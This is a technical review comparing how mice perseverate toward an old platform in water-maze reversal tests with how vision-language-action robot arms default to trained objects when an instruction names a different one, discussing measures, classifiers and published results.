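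Escape time is a poor measure of how a mouse searches after the platform has moved. Garthe and Kempermann (2013) point out in *An old test for new neurons* that it also depends on swimming speed, floating and motivation. In several thousand trials from their laboratory, 10 to 15% of the swims whose times suggested accurate memory of the place were by mice that had circled at the platform's distance from the wall until they ran into the platform.

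### What the measures did at reversal

Cooke and colleagues tested Pathfinder, their program for analyzing swimming paths, on 35 mice in a pool 110 cm wide. The mice had four trials a day, each up to 60 seconds long, for 8 days. They then had a probe trial, a day of retraining, and 3 days of reversal with the platform on the opposite side.

Escape time, initial heading error and average heading error all fell over the reversal days. Ideal path error, which is based on summed distance to the goal, also fell, as did path entropy, a measure of how disordered a swim is relative to the goal. Most of the improvement came after the first day, and path entropy kept falling between the second and third days. Females had a larger initial heading error than males on the first day but matched them on the other measures.

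All five measures are relative to the new platform, so they show that the mice were off course but not where they went instead. Heatmaps showed that on the first reversal day the mice spent most of their time around the old site, as they had in the probe trial. When Cooke and colleagues entered the old site as a second goal, the program found a number of direct swims to it on the first day, but these soon disappeared.

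A mouse's heading is a weaker clue to its goal in a pool than in a corridor. Suppose the old platform was in the northeast quadrant and the new one is in the southwest, each halfway between the center and the wall. For a mouse starting at the north edge, the directions to the two sites are only 43° apart. Mice also usually enter the water facing the wall, so they may turn during the first second of swimming.

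The distance added by visiting the old site also depends heavily on where the mouse starts. In a pool 180 cm wide, swimming from the north edge to the new platform by way of the old site adds about 30 cm to a 126-cm route. From the south edge, it adds about 150 cm to a 66-cm route. An average over all starting points mixes small detours with large ones.

### How software sorts swims into strategies

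Pathfinder also labels each swim with one strategy. It checks the path against a list of strategies, from the most spatially precise to the least, and assigns the first one whose numerical limits the path meets. For example, a swim counts as random only if it covers enough of the pool and fits no earlier strategy on the list. The times below are averages over all 15 days of the experiment.

| Strategy, in the order checked | What the mouse does | Mean escape time |
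|---|---|---|
| Direct path | swims almost straight to the goal | 2.9 s |
| Focal search | searches close to the goal | 3.6 s |
| Directed search | stays in a corridor that widens toward the goal | 6.7 s |
| Indirect search | heads for the goal less directly | 5.8 s |
| Chaining | circles at the goal's distance from the wall | 29 s |
| Scanning | searches the central part of the pool | 32 s |
| Random search | covers much of the pool | 38 s |
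| Thigmotaxis | swims along the wall | 58 s |

The label a swim gets depends on which site counts as the goal. On the first reversal day, most swims were classified as scanning relative to the new platform, and Cooke and colleagues took this to mean that the mice knew how to do the task but not where the platform was. A mouse that swims straight to the old site and then searches more widely could also get that label, though the same swim would begin as a direct path if it were classified relative to the old site.

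The labels are also unreliable for single trials. Two people who classified all the swims by eye agreed on 65% of them. Their labels matched the program's for about 80% of direct paths and wall-following swims, but for only 25 to 75% of the other types. The program's and raters' results were similar when averaged over days, so the labels are better suited to comparing groups than to identifying one animal's detour.

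Other programs have a separate category for searching the old site. Garthe, Behr and Kempermann (2009), in *Adult-Generated Hippocampal Neurons Allow the Flexible Use of Spatially Precise Learning Strategies*, call it perseverance and detect it from the path's average distance to the previous goal. Latif-Hernandez, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Quinolinic acid injection in mouse medial prefrontal cortex affects reversal learning abilities*, label a search perseveration if it is confined to the quadrant that used to hold the platform, and give it a different label if it is confined to any other wrong quadrant. Searches with the second label could serve as the control for visits to the old site.

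### Similar escape times, different searches

Strategies can differ between groups even when escape times do not reliably differ. *Unraveling Early Signs of Navigational Impairment in APPswe/PS1dE9 Mice* (Karunakaran, 2020) compared 18 ordinary male mice with 18 male APP/PS1 mice, which carry added genes linked to inherited Alzheimer's disease. All were two months old, an age at which the APP/PS1 strain has no identifiable amyloid plaques. They trained for five days with a hidden platform in one quadrant, then five more with it in the opposite quadrant.

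During reversal both groups got faster, and the difference between their escape times fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.0626). Their mix of strategies differed clearly (P < 0.0001). Ordinary mice mostly used scanning, directed search and direct swims, while the APP/PS1 mice spread their swims over those three plus chaining and focal search. The groups differed significantly in their use of chaining, focal search, direct swims and scanning, with P values ranging from 0.0027 for chaining to 0.0326 for scanning.

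A P value of 0.0626 is weak evidence that the groups' escape times were the same. The earlier training days are a better example, because escape times were almost indistinguishable (P = 0.91) but the APP/PS1 mice swam in tight loops more often (P = 0.0035).

The strategy results also have weaknesses. One investigator assigned a main strategy to each swim by eye, and two colleagues then checked the labels. The degrees of freedom in the reversal test, 7 and 28, match eight strategies measured on five days, so the test seems to have treated days rather than mice as the independent units. It therefore provides little information about how much individual mice varied. The scheme also had no category for searching the old site, so although the APP/PS1 mice took different paths, the labels don't show whether the old platform influenced those paths.

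### Outdated belief or habit

A mouse that swims to the old site on the first reversal trial can't know that the platform has moved. The old site is its best guess, so it isn't disregarding anything by going there. Probe trials show that mice stop relying on this guess within a minute. In the first 10 seconds, Cooke and colleagues' mice searched near where the platform had been. Over longer stretches chaining became common, and over the full minute most swims counted as scanning or random search.

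Returning to the old site after finding the platform elsewhere looks more like habit. But how strange it is depends on how the animal expects platforms to behave. Cooke and colleagues' mice had 36 training trials with the platform at the old site. Suppose a mouse treats each trial as a fresh draw between two sites with fixed but unknown odds. After it has found the platform $k$ times at the new site, Laplace's rule of succession gives

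$$P(\text{old site next}) = \frac{36+1}{36+k+2}.$$

This is 0.95 after one find and still 0.74 after all 12 reversal trials, so such a mouse should try the old site first on every reversal trial. If the mouse instead expects the platform to move only rarely, with probability $h$ between trials, then after one find it should expect the platform at the new site on the next trial with probability $1-h$, and so switch almost at once.

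By the end of the second day, after eight trials, the real mice were searching as precisely as they had at the end of the original training. They relearned much faster than the first model predicts. They were slower than the second model predicts, but a mouse may also need several trials to memorize a new place. We would therefore expect some return visits to the old location from a mouse that is still learning, even if it has no habit of going there.

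Garthe and colleagues found that the old preference lasted longer in mice treated with temozolomide, a drug that largely stopped the birth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area important for spatial memory. After three days of six trials each, the researchers moved the platform. On the first trial afterwards, both treated and untreated mice favored the old quadrant. By the end of the second day, untreated mice had learned the new site, but treated mice had largely failed to and still tended to swim to the old one. The perseverance label distinguished the groups only on trials from the first day, so the evidence for the second day comes from maps of where the mice swam and from a final probe trial. *De novo DNA methylation controls neuronal maturation during adult hippocampal neurogenesis* describes a similar pattern in genetically altered mice, which learned the first site normally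 but spent extra time in the old quadrant on the second day after the move.

Garthe and colleagues explain this persistence as a memory problem, although it looks like habit. In their account, new neurons help the hippocampus keep similar situations apart, and without them the old location interferes with learning the new one. A mouse that can't remember the new site has few better options than trying the old one. However, at least half of the treated mice did develop searches directed toward the new site. If those mice still went to the old site first, not knowing the new one would be a less convincing explanation.

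Mice can also relearn slowly without being drawn back to the old site. Latif-Hernandez and colleagues trained mice for ten days, damaged part of the medial prefrontal cortex in some of them, and then moved the platform. The damaged mice swam farther than controls during reversal, but the same damage did not impair another group whose platform stayed in place. Perseveration was very low in both reversal groups. The damaged mice used a mixture of strategies and circled repetitively more than the controls. Yet a heatmap from a probe trial shows that they searched the old quadrant more than the controls did. Assigning one strategy label to a whole trial can miss a visit to the old quadrant that takes up only part of the trial.

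A better test for habit gives the animal information about the new location. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which a landmark stood in the pool at a fixed offset from the hidden platform. The experimenters moved both at the start of every four-trial session. With experience, an animal could learn that the last session's site was now wrong and that the landmark indicated the right one. Intact animals still lingered at the previous site at first, and on the first trial of each session they did worse than animals with hippocampal damage. An outdated belief is a less natural explanation here, because the platform moved every session. But remembering where the platform was last found was useful on the other three trials, so the lingering may come from a rule that usually worked.

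*Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* describes an experiment in which rats learned to reach a platform that always stood in the same place. The platform had a visible marker, which the experimenters hid on some trials. They then moved the marked platform to the opposite side, in plain view. Half of the intact rats swam straight to it, as did the rats with hippocampal damage. The other intact rats swam to the old place first and then directly to the marked platform.

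*Place vs. Response Learning* explains that researchers use this kind of test to tell whether a rat learned a place or learned to approach the marker. The full path suggests that some rats had learned both. But the trials with a hidden marker had taught the rats that a platform could be in the old place without a visible marker, so checking there made some sense.

A path can serve both goals without both influencing every step. *Modeling the Contributions of Basal Ganglia and Hippocampus to Spatial Navigation* (Sukumar, Rengaswamy and Chakravarthy, 2012) describes a simulated rat with one system for approaching a visible platform and another for navigating by place. Each system estimates the value of the rat's current position, and the one with the higher estimate controls the next movement. Such a rat could start toward the old place and finish at the visible platform with only one system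 in control at any moment.

A mouse has to discover that the platform has moved, so it can reasonably search the old location first. An agent with a commanded goal in its input has the new goal before its first move. If the agent can use the command and the old location is not on the way, even a first trip there needs an explanation.

### The same classification applied to simulated agents

In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) trained artificial agents to find an invisible platform in a simulated square pool. They turned each path into an image and trained a neural network to sort the images into five types: stuck, circling, corner testing, indirect and direct. The network was right about 80% of the time, and over 90% when it only had to separate the last three types, which use spatial information, from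 the first two. In the two harder versions of the task with a single small poster as a landmark, circling was common early in training and then gave way mainly to direct paths and corner testing, much as rodents move from unspecific to precise searches.

In a corner test, the agent goes to one corner, usually the one it is facing, and then corrects its course toward the platform. Liu and Borisyuk never moved the platform, so this path wasn't a detour to an old goal followed by a late correction, though it looks like one. Their agents couldn't turn and move forward at the same time, and going straight ahead to check a corner could take less time than turning to look for the right one.

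In one version of the pool, the wall colors made two opposite corners indistinguishable, and the best policy was to try the nearer one in view and then the other. The classifier labeled the path direct when the first corner was correct and a corner test when it was wrong. This policy produced both labels about equally often.

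## Robot arms asked for a different object in a familiar scene

A robot arm is told its new goal before it moves, unlike a mouse in reversal training. Researchers can therefore keep a scene as it was in training, name a different object in the instruction, and see whether the arm goes to that object or to the one it has always picked up there.

### The robots and their tasks

Most of these arms run on VLAs. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, train it further on a large collection of robot demonstrations, and then fine-tune it on the tasks it will perform. A VLA takes in images, an instruction and often the arm's own position, and predicts a short run of movements called an action chunk. The arm carries out some or all of the chunk before the model receives new images and predicts the next one. If the arm completes a 16-step chunk, it can't correct a wrong start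 until step 17.

Many of the experiments use LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated arm, one camera facing the scene and one on the wrist. Each action is seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. LIBERO provides both the demonstrations and the tests, so researchers know what each policy practiced in each scene. *LIBERO* (2023) describes suites of ten tasks that differ in only one respect, plus a suite of longer tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often three VLAs completed these tasks when the instruction was left blank.

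| Suite | What differs between tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the bowl to be put on a plate stands | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | which object the arm must pick up | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Goal | the task, with the same objects in the same places | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |
| Long | the task, with several stages in each | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |

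With instructions, all three models succeeded at least 85% of the time on every suite. As Lian and colleagues also found, the image alone is a poor guide on the Goal suite. Whether $\pi_0$ is the most obedient of the three depends heavily on the test, even though its success rate drops far more than the others' without an instruction.

### Which object the gripper touched

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, by keeping LIBERO's scene layouts and writing other feasible instructions for them. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects that were only background in training. CF-Object names different objects, CF-Long has longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD uses objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. Each policy attempted each task 50 times.

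For $\pi_{0.5}$, they also mapped where the gripper grasped over 50 trials of CF-Spatial tasks. With the trained instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the object from the scene's training task, and most were still there with no instruction. With a changed instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the trained one. The instruction evidently had some effect, but a map that pools 50 trials can't show whether the arm switched between objects within a trial. An arm that goes straight to the bowl in half the trials and straight to the plate in the other half produces the same map as one that visits both in every trial.

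The contact rates come closer to describing a single episode. Fang and colleagues measured the share of episodes in which the gripper touched the requested object and the share in which it touched the trained object, whether or not the arm finished either task. Each cell below gives the rate for the requested object first and the trained object second.

| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD |
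|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% / 84.7% | 2.0% / 99.6% | 4.0% / 62.9% | 6.0% / 87.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70.9% / 37.1% | 6.0% / 59.4% | 20.4% / 83.1% | 18.0% / 72.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.3% / 61.3% | 11.4% / 68.8% | 51.6% / 58.4% | 20.7% / 74.0% |

$\pi_0$ touched the requested object in most CF-Spatial episodes but in only 6.0% of CF-Object episodes. A policy can rely on having an instruction without being able to follow a new one.

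These failures look like a scene shortcut, where the robot does whatever task usually goes with the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes this from an instruction shortcut, where the robot goes to the place the named object used to be.

### Attraction or inability

A policy might touch the wrong object because it can't recognize or reach the right one. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the trained object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions.

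| Policy | Touched requested object, before → after | Completed requested task, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Removing the trained object doesn't make a policy better at recognizing or grasping another one, so if inability had caused all the failures, the rates should have stayed the same. The 25-point increase in contact must come from episodes where the policy was able to reach the requested object but the trained object's presence interfered, which is good evidence for attraction.

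It is less clear whether the trained object itself attracted the arm. Removing that object also makes the scene look less like the one in training, so the default may have depended on the whole scene. And with one object fewer on the table, an arm that grasps at random will pick the requested one more often. Removing some other object instead would test both possibilities, because it would change the scene and reduce the number of objects while leaving the trained object in place.

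Attraction to the trained object doesn't explain every failure either. With that object removed, OpenVLA-OFT still missed the requested object in about two thirds of episodes. In some of those episodes the arm may have lacked the skill, and in others it may have gone to the empty spot where the trained object had been.

### Episodes that touched both objects

For $\pi_0$ on CF-Spatial, the two contact rates add up to more than 100%, so some episodes must have counted toward both. The smallest possible overlap is

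$$P(\text{both}) \ge P(\text{requested}) + P(\text{trained}) - 1 = 0.709 + 0.371 - 1 = 0.080.$$

The arm touched both objects in at least 8.0% of episodes (60 of 750) and at most 37.1%, the smaller of the two rates. The count equals the minimum only if the arm touched at least one of the objects in every episode. Each episode in which it touched neither adds one to the number in which it touched both. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.6%. For $\pi_{0.5}$ on CF-Long it gives 10.0%, but a long instruction can involve several objects, so touching both may be part of the task.

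The calculation requires both rates to come from the same episodes. Fang and colleagues don't state this outright, but they report both rates under the changed instructions with 50 trials per task, which strongly suggests it. If the rates came from separate batches of 750 runs, the bound would still apply to the underlying probabilities, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Zero overlap would then be unlikely, but the exact minimum would be uncertain.

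Some arms visited both objects, and the rates don't show in which order. Suppose one arm touches the trained bowl at step 40 and the requested plate at step 95, and another touches the plate at step 40 and the bowl at step 95. Each episode counts toward both rates, but the first arm made a late correction, while the second lapsed from the commanded goal to the default. The time of first contact with each object distinguishes the two cases. The length of each contact also helps, since a gripper can brush against a bowl on its way to something else.

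$\pi_0$ touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes but completed the task in only 34.4%, so it often reached the right object and then failed to do what was asked with it. An arm that fumbles a grasp still has time left, and it might then go to the object it was trained on, because that is the most practiced behavior in that scene.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 20 demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they told a real robot running the model to put only the apple on the tray, it went on to add the banana in 8 of 10 trials. The first half of each path matched the command, but it also matched the start of the trained sequence, so it is weak evidence that the robot was following the command.

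Late corrections may be harder for these policies. *DeRail* (2026) changed the instruction partway through LIBERO Goal episodes and discarded the remaining movements from the old chunk. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the new task 90.0% of the time when the change came at step 10, 73.3% at step 15, 52.2% at step 20 and 34.4% at step 25. Once the gripper was close to an object, policies tended to go on and grasp it, even when they had been fine-tuned on the instruction "remain still". An arm that has already reached the trained bowl is in the same position, whereas one that has reached a background object has no practiced movement to continue. These results are too weak a basis for sorting the 60 episodes, but my guess is that lapses are at least as likely as corrections.

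### A new target that is encoded but not pursued

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) counted committed approaches, in which the arm clearly went for an object or tried to handle it, rather than just touching it. They used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite and changed only the target's name in each instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket." The new target was always visible, within reach and present in the training data. Because the movement and the destination stayed the same, inability is a less likely explanation for failure than in CF-Spatial.

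They tested two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the camera images will change. The VLAs also ran on real arms in six scenes.

| Policy | Approached new target | Completed new task | Approached original target | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, simulated | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
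| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, real | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The arm almost always went for the original target, but it finished the task less reliably than usual. In simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the original task in only about 80% of the trials where it approached the original target, whereas it completes 98.2% of Object tasks when the instruction matches the scene. An unfamiliar instruction can disrupt a movement without supplying a rival goal. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut success on the original task to 64.9%, even though most such sentences give the arm nothing sensible to do. The lower completion rate therefore doesn't show that a request for the milk was drawing the arm away from the ketchup.

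Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the VLAs' internal activations encode the new target. They averaged the activations over the words of the instruction and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the named object. The probe was almost always right on examples it had not seen. This rules out the explanation that the model loses the new name altogether. But the averaged activations include those for the name itself, so the probe's success is unsurprising. It also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information.

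Evidence from the part of the model that generates movement is more relevant. Jiang and colleagues recorded one successful episode per policy, fed the same images back in with different instructions, and decoded the movement prediction at each layer. Naming another visible object changed the predictions more than naming an absent one, but less than a random sentence did. The instruction therefore affected how the model calculated movement. However, the squared difference they used measures the size of a change, not its direction, so the new predictions may not have been any closer to the new target.

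They also estimated how much each kind of input contributed, through the model's attention, to the predicted movement. Instruction words accounted for 25.6 to 27.9% in $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T, the figures were 18.5 to 23.4% and 13.5%. Images or the arm's own state contributed more. A quarter may still be enough to decide between two objects, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found a causal mechanism.

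Fine-tuning appears to matter. Before it, $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations for the instruction grouped mainly by the named object. Afterwards, the middle-layer activations grouped mainly by scene, although the probe could still recover the name. *DeRail* found a similar loss further along in the $\pi_{0.5}$ network. Differences between tasks persisted throughout the language part but became much weaker in the part that generates movements.

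### Reading a heading from a predicted movement

To find out whether an instruction moves the arm in the right direction, one can treat a predicted chunk as the start of a path. Each step $t$ in the chunk predicts a small displacement $\Delta \hat{x}_t$ of the gripper. Adding them up gives the net movement, and projecting that onto a unit vector $u$ in the instructed direction gives the progress along it:

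$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta \hat{x}_t, \qquad \text{progress} = \hat{p} \cdot u, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\hat{p}\cdot u}{\lVert \hat{p}\rVert}.$$

A positive projection means the gripper would end up farther in the instructed direction. The angle $\theta$ is the heading error. Both are worth reporting, because a movement of 1 cm in the instructed direction and 9 cm sideways has a positive projection but a heading error of 84°.

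Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LA4VLA* on a VLA trained on short movements, with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". They changed the image while keeping the instruction and the arm's state fixed. The conflicting images came from demonstrations of movement in the opposite direction. Each row below covers 100 cases, and the cosine compares the predicted movement with the one a demonstrator made under the same instruction.

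| Image | Predictions with positive progress | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from the opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

With no image, or with an unrelated image from the same scene, predictions followed the instruction slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the conflicting image, most predictions went against the instruction. Having the wrong image can't alone explain this, because the unrelated image was also wrong and turned far fewer predictions against the instruction.

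The mean cosine was 0.03, which shows that the policy didn't simply follow the image instead. If 35% of predictions had gone straight in the instructed direction and 65% straight in the opposite one, the mean would have been −0.30. Even if all the movements in the instructed direction had been perfectly aligned, the rest would have averaged only about −0.49, a heading error of around 120°, so many of the wrong movements must have been oblique. The image and instruction may have pushed the predictions in opposite directions and partly canceled, leaving a small net movement whose direction depended on noise. Or the unfamiliar combination may have scattered the predictions, as removing the image did. The length of each movement would help distinguish these explanations, since cancellation should make it short.

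Lin and colleagues measured predicted movements that no arm carried out, so no late correction was possible. Adding up the whole chunk can also hide an early detour. If a chunk goes 3 cm toward the trained object and then 5 cm back toward the requested one, its net movement is 2 cm in the right direction. Adding up only the first few steps is a better measure of initial heading. Checking whether the arm then follows a complete demonstrated path requires comparing the whole path with the demonstrations.

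In a scene with two objects, it is useful to measure how much the instruction changes the arm's heading. Let $a_{\text{image}}$ be the movement predicted from the image alone and $a_{\text{both}}$ the movement predicted from the image and instruction together. If the policy ignores the instruction, the two are the same. If the instruction has an effect but is too weak to override the default, $a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{image}}$ points toward the requested object even while $a_{\text{both}}$ still points toward the trained one.

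Fang and colleagues turned this difference into a way of controlling the arm. They replaced the predicted movement with

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{both}} - a_{\text{image}}),$$

where $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary policy and larger values amplify the instruction's effect. Suppose the trained object is on the left, the image alone predicts 10 mm to the left, and the instruction reduces this to 4 mm. With $\omega = 1.5$ the arm moves 1 mm to the left, and with $\omega = 2$ it moves 2 mm to the right.

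Using $\omega = 1.5$ with $\pi_{0.5}$ raised average contact with the requested object across LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 40.5% and lowered contact with the trained object from 65.6% to 59.8%. With a separately trained image-only model, which gave a better estimate of $a_{\text{image}}$, the two rates were 46.3% and 52.2%. Neither method used new demonstrations of the requested tasks, so the instruction must already have been influencing the arm, but too weakly to overcome the default. That influence may only have pushed the arm away from the trained object, leaving it free to reach others, much as it was when the trained object was absent. Counting contacts with objects that were neither trained nor requested would show whether this was the case.

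When OpenVLA-OFT supplied both predictions, the same treatment raised its contact with the requested object only from 4.7% to 5.8%, even with $\omega = 3$, which suggests that there was very little instruction signal to amplify. A policy may also respond to the instruction at only some points of a path. In *DeRail*'s examples from LIBERO Goal, the movements predicted under four different instructions nearly coincided at one position and pointed in clearly different directions at another. OpenVLA-OFT's attention to the image also responded less to a changed instruction partway through a task than at the start.

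## Robot arms that replay demonstrated paths

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the vision-language-action model $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned on LIBERO, 381 times with a changed instruction or scene. They classified each rollout (one whole episode run by the policy) by comparing it with the tasks demonstrated in training. In 200 rollouts the arm did the original task, in 59 it did another task from its training, and in 5 it spliced together segments of familiar tasks. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 101, and followed no coherent path in the remaining 16.

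The most important result for the study of detours is that there were few splices, paths that begin as one task and end as another. Splices should be common if the commanded goal and the default compete at every step. Their rarity suggests that the arm settles on a task near the start and then carries it through.

### What the arm did after each change

An annotator gave every rollout one of seven labels. Four of them separate clear from approximate execution of the source task and of the changed task, and the table combines clear and approximate execution for each task. The other three labels cover another trained task, a mixture of segments, and a collapse.

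| Suite | Change | Rollouts | Source task | Other trained task | Splice | Correct or nearly | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal | new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal | new destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Goal | several of these at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Goal | only the first step of the instruction | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
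| Long | one of two objects replaced | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Long | new destination | 30 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | instruction from another task | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Object | target swapped with another object | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Object | target shifted 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Object | swapped and shifted | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial | new object | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
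| Spatial | new location for the bowl | 60 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 5 |
| Spatial | new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Goal results show that the arm used language. All ten Goal tasks share a scene, so the arm couldn't have identified the source task from the image. When the verb changed and the arm still did that task, it must have relied on the unchanged words. When several words changed, it usually did a different trained task. Chen and colleagues call this instruction-action binding, meaning that the policy uses the instruction to recall a familiar path and vision to adjust how the arm follows it, but doesn't combine the two to work out what the task now requires.

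Some of the switches to other tasks may instead have happened because an unfamiliar combination of words triggered a fallback task, as gibberish did in Xie and Alanwar's tests.

The overall shares also depend on which changes the researchers chose. Familiar behavior, including splices, made up 69% of all rollouts. A familiar behavior could still be valid in the tests with 10 cm shifts or new bowl locations. Without those tests, familiar behavior made up 87% of the remaining 291 rollouts. The researchers also adjusted or dropped some cases by hand to keep the scenes workable. The 69% therefore applies to this set of tests and is not a general rate for the policy.

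A second annotator independently labeled 117 rollouts, one from each combination of task and change. The two agreed 90.6% of the time on whether the arm had followed a familiar path. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that two people would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.906 - 0.577}{1 - 0.577} \approx 0.78,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.89, so the distinction between familiar and correct behavior is fairly reliable.

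The count of splices is less reliable. With the labels merged into five groups, the annotators agreed on 83.8% of rollouts. But their average F1 score, which measures agreement on each label and weights rare and common labels equally, was only 58.5%. They must have disagreed often about some labels, most likely rare ones such as splices. The count could also miss brief detours, because an arm that starts toward the old object, then turns around and finishes the changed task might be labeled "approximate".

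### Matching paths that run at different speeds

Chen and colleagues also checked some labels automatically by finding the demonstration closest to each rollout. Comparing two paths step by step can give the wrong answer when one arm moves more slowly or pauses. Dynamic time warping (DTW) avoids this by letting one position in a path match several consecutive positions in the other, as long as the matches stay in order.

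Suppose a gripper moves along a line and waits for one step before setting off, so its positions in a rollout are 0, 0, 2, 5. Demonstration A reaches for a far object, with positions 0, 2, 4, 6, and demonstration B reaches for a near one, with positions 0, 1, 2, 2. The differences between the rollout and each demonstration, added up over the steps, are $0+2+2+1=5$ for A and $0+1+0+3=4$ for B. The wait makes B look like a better match, although the gripper has passed the near object.

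DTW fills in a table. If $x_i$ is the rollout's $i$-th position and $a_j$ the demonstration's $j$-th, each cell holds the smallest total distance for matching the two paths up to that point:

$$D(i,j) = |x_i - a_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}.$$

The top-left cell is just the distance between the starting positions, and cells along the edges use whichever neighbors exist. For demonstration A, this gives:

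| Rollout position | A at 0 | A at 2 | A at 4 | A at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The top row matches the rollout's first position with every position in A, so the distances 0, 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12. In the third row, the distance between the rollout's 2 and A's 2 is 0, and the smallest earlier total is also 0, so the cell holds 0. The bottom-right cell adds a distance of 1 to the smallest of its neighbors 6, 1 and 2, which gives a total of 2. The same procedure gives 4 for demonstration B, so DTW correctly picks A.

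The real version compared the positions of the gripper and the objects over time. Chen and colleagues applied it to the 99 Goal rollouts that people had labeled as the source task or another trained task. The nearest demonstration belonged to the labeled task in 87 of them. A simpler measure, which resampled the paths to a common length and compared the gripper's position and opening, agreed in 83.

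The check supports the labels for whole replays, but it is poor at detecting detours. Waiting at a point on the demonstrated path adds nothing to the DTW distance, so the method can't detect hesitation. The nearest demonstration also belongs to a single task, so a spliced path would be labeled with whichever task it resembled more overall. One could look for splices by cutting each rollout into short windows, finding the nearest demonstration for each window, and noting where the task changes.

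### Choosing an object and steering toward it

An arm that goes to the wrong object might be repeating fixed movements, or it might be using vision to reach a badly chosen target. Tests on the Object suite distinguish between the two. When Chen and colleagues moved the named object by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they swapped the named object with another one, the arm went to whatever now stood in the usual place in 25 of 30.

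They then combined the changes. Suppose the instruction names the soup, and the researchers put the milk in the soup's usual place, move the soup elsewhere, and shift the milk by 10 cm. An arm that repeats fixed movements should close its gripper at the soup's old position, while one that chooses by name should go to the soup. In all 9 trials of this kind, the arm chose the wrong object, the one put in the named object's usual place, but still steered to its shifted position.

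Accurate steering is therefore not evidence that the arm chose correctly. A smooth path that ends exactly on an object shows only that the arm could detect the object. A path that adjusts to a shift also doesn't show that the default has weakened, because the default may determine what the arm steers toward.

Even nine successes in nine trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the shift was small. *RageVLA* (2026) tested $\pi_{0.5}$ with larger shifts, moving the target object along either of two table axes. The policy succeeded in about 60% of episodes at 14 cm, in 7 to 11% at 28 cm, and in none at 35 cm, even when the object was still within reach. The arm may have moved toward the usual place and corrected its course when it saw something nearby. That would still combine a default with visual guidance, but the policy would be selecting a region of the table rather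 than an object.

Other evidence suggests that the steering depends on current images. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded part of $\pi_{0.5}$'s internal activity while a real arm did one task. They then moved that task's object by 10 to 15 cm and inserted the recording while the arm was supposed to do a different task. In all 50 trials with the recording inserted, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording and closed on the wrong block or on empty air. Without the recording, the arm went to the object's new position.

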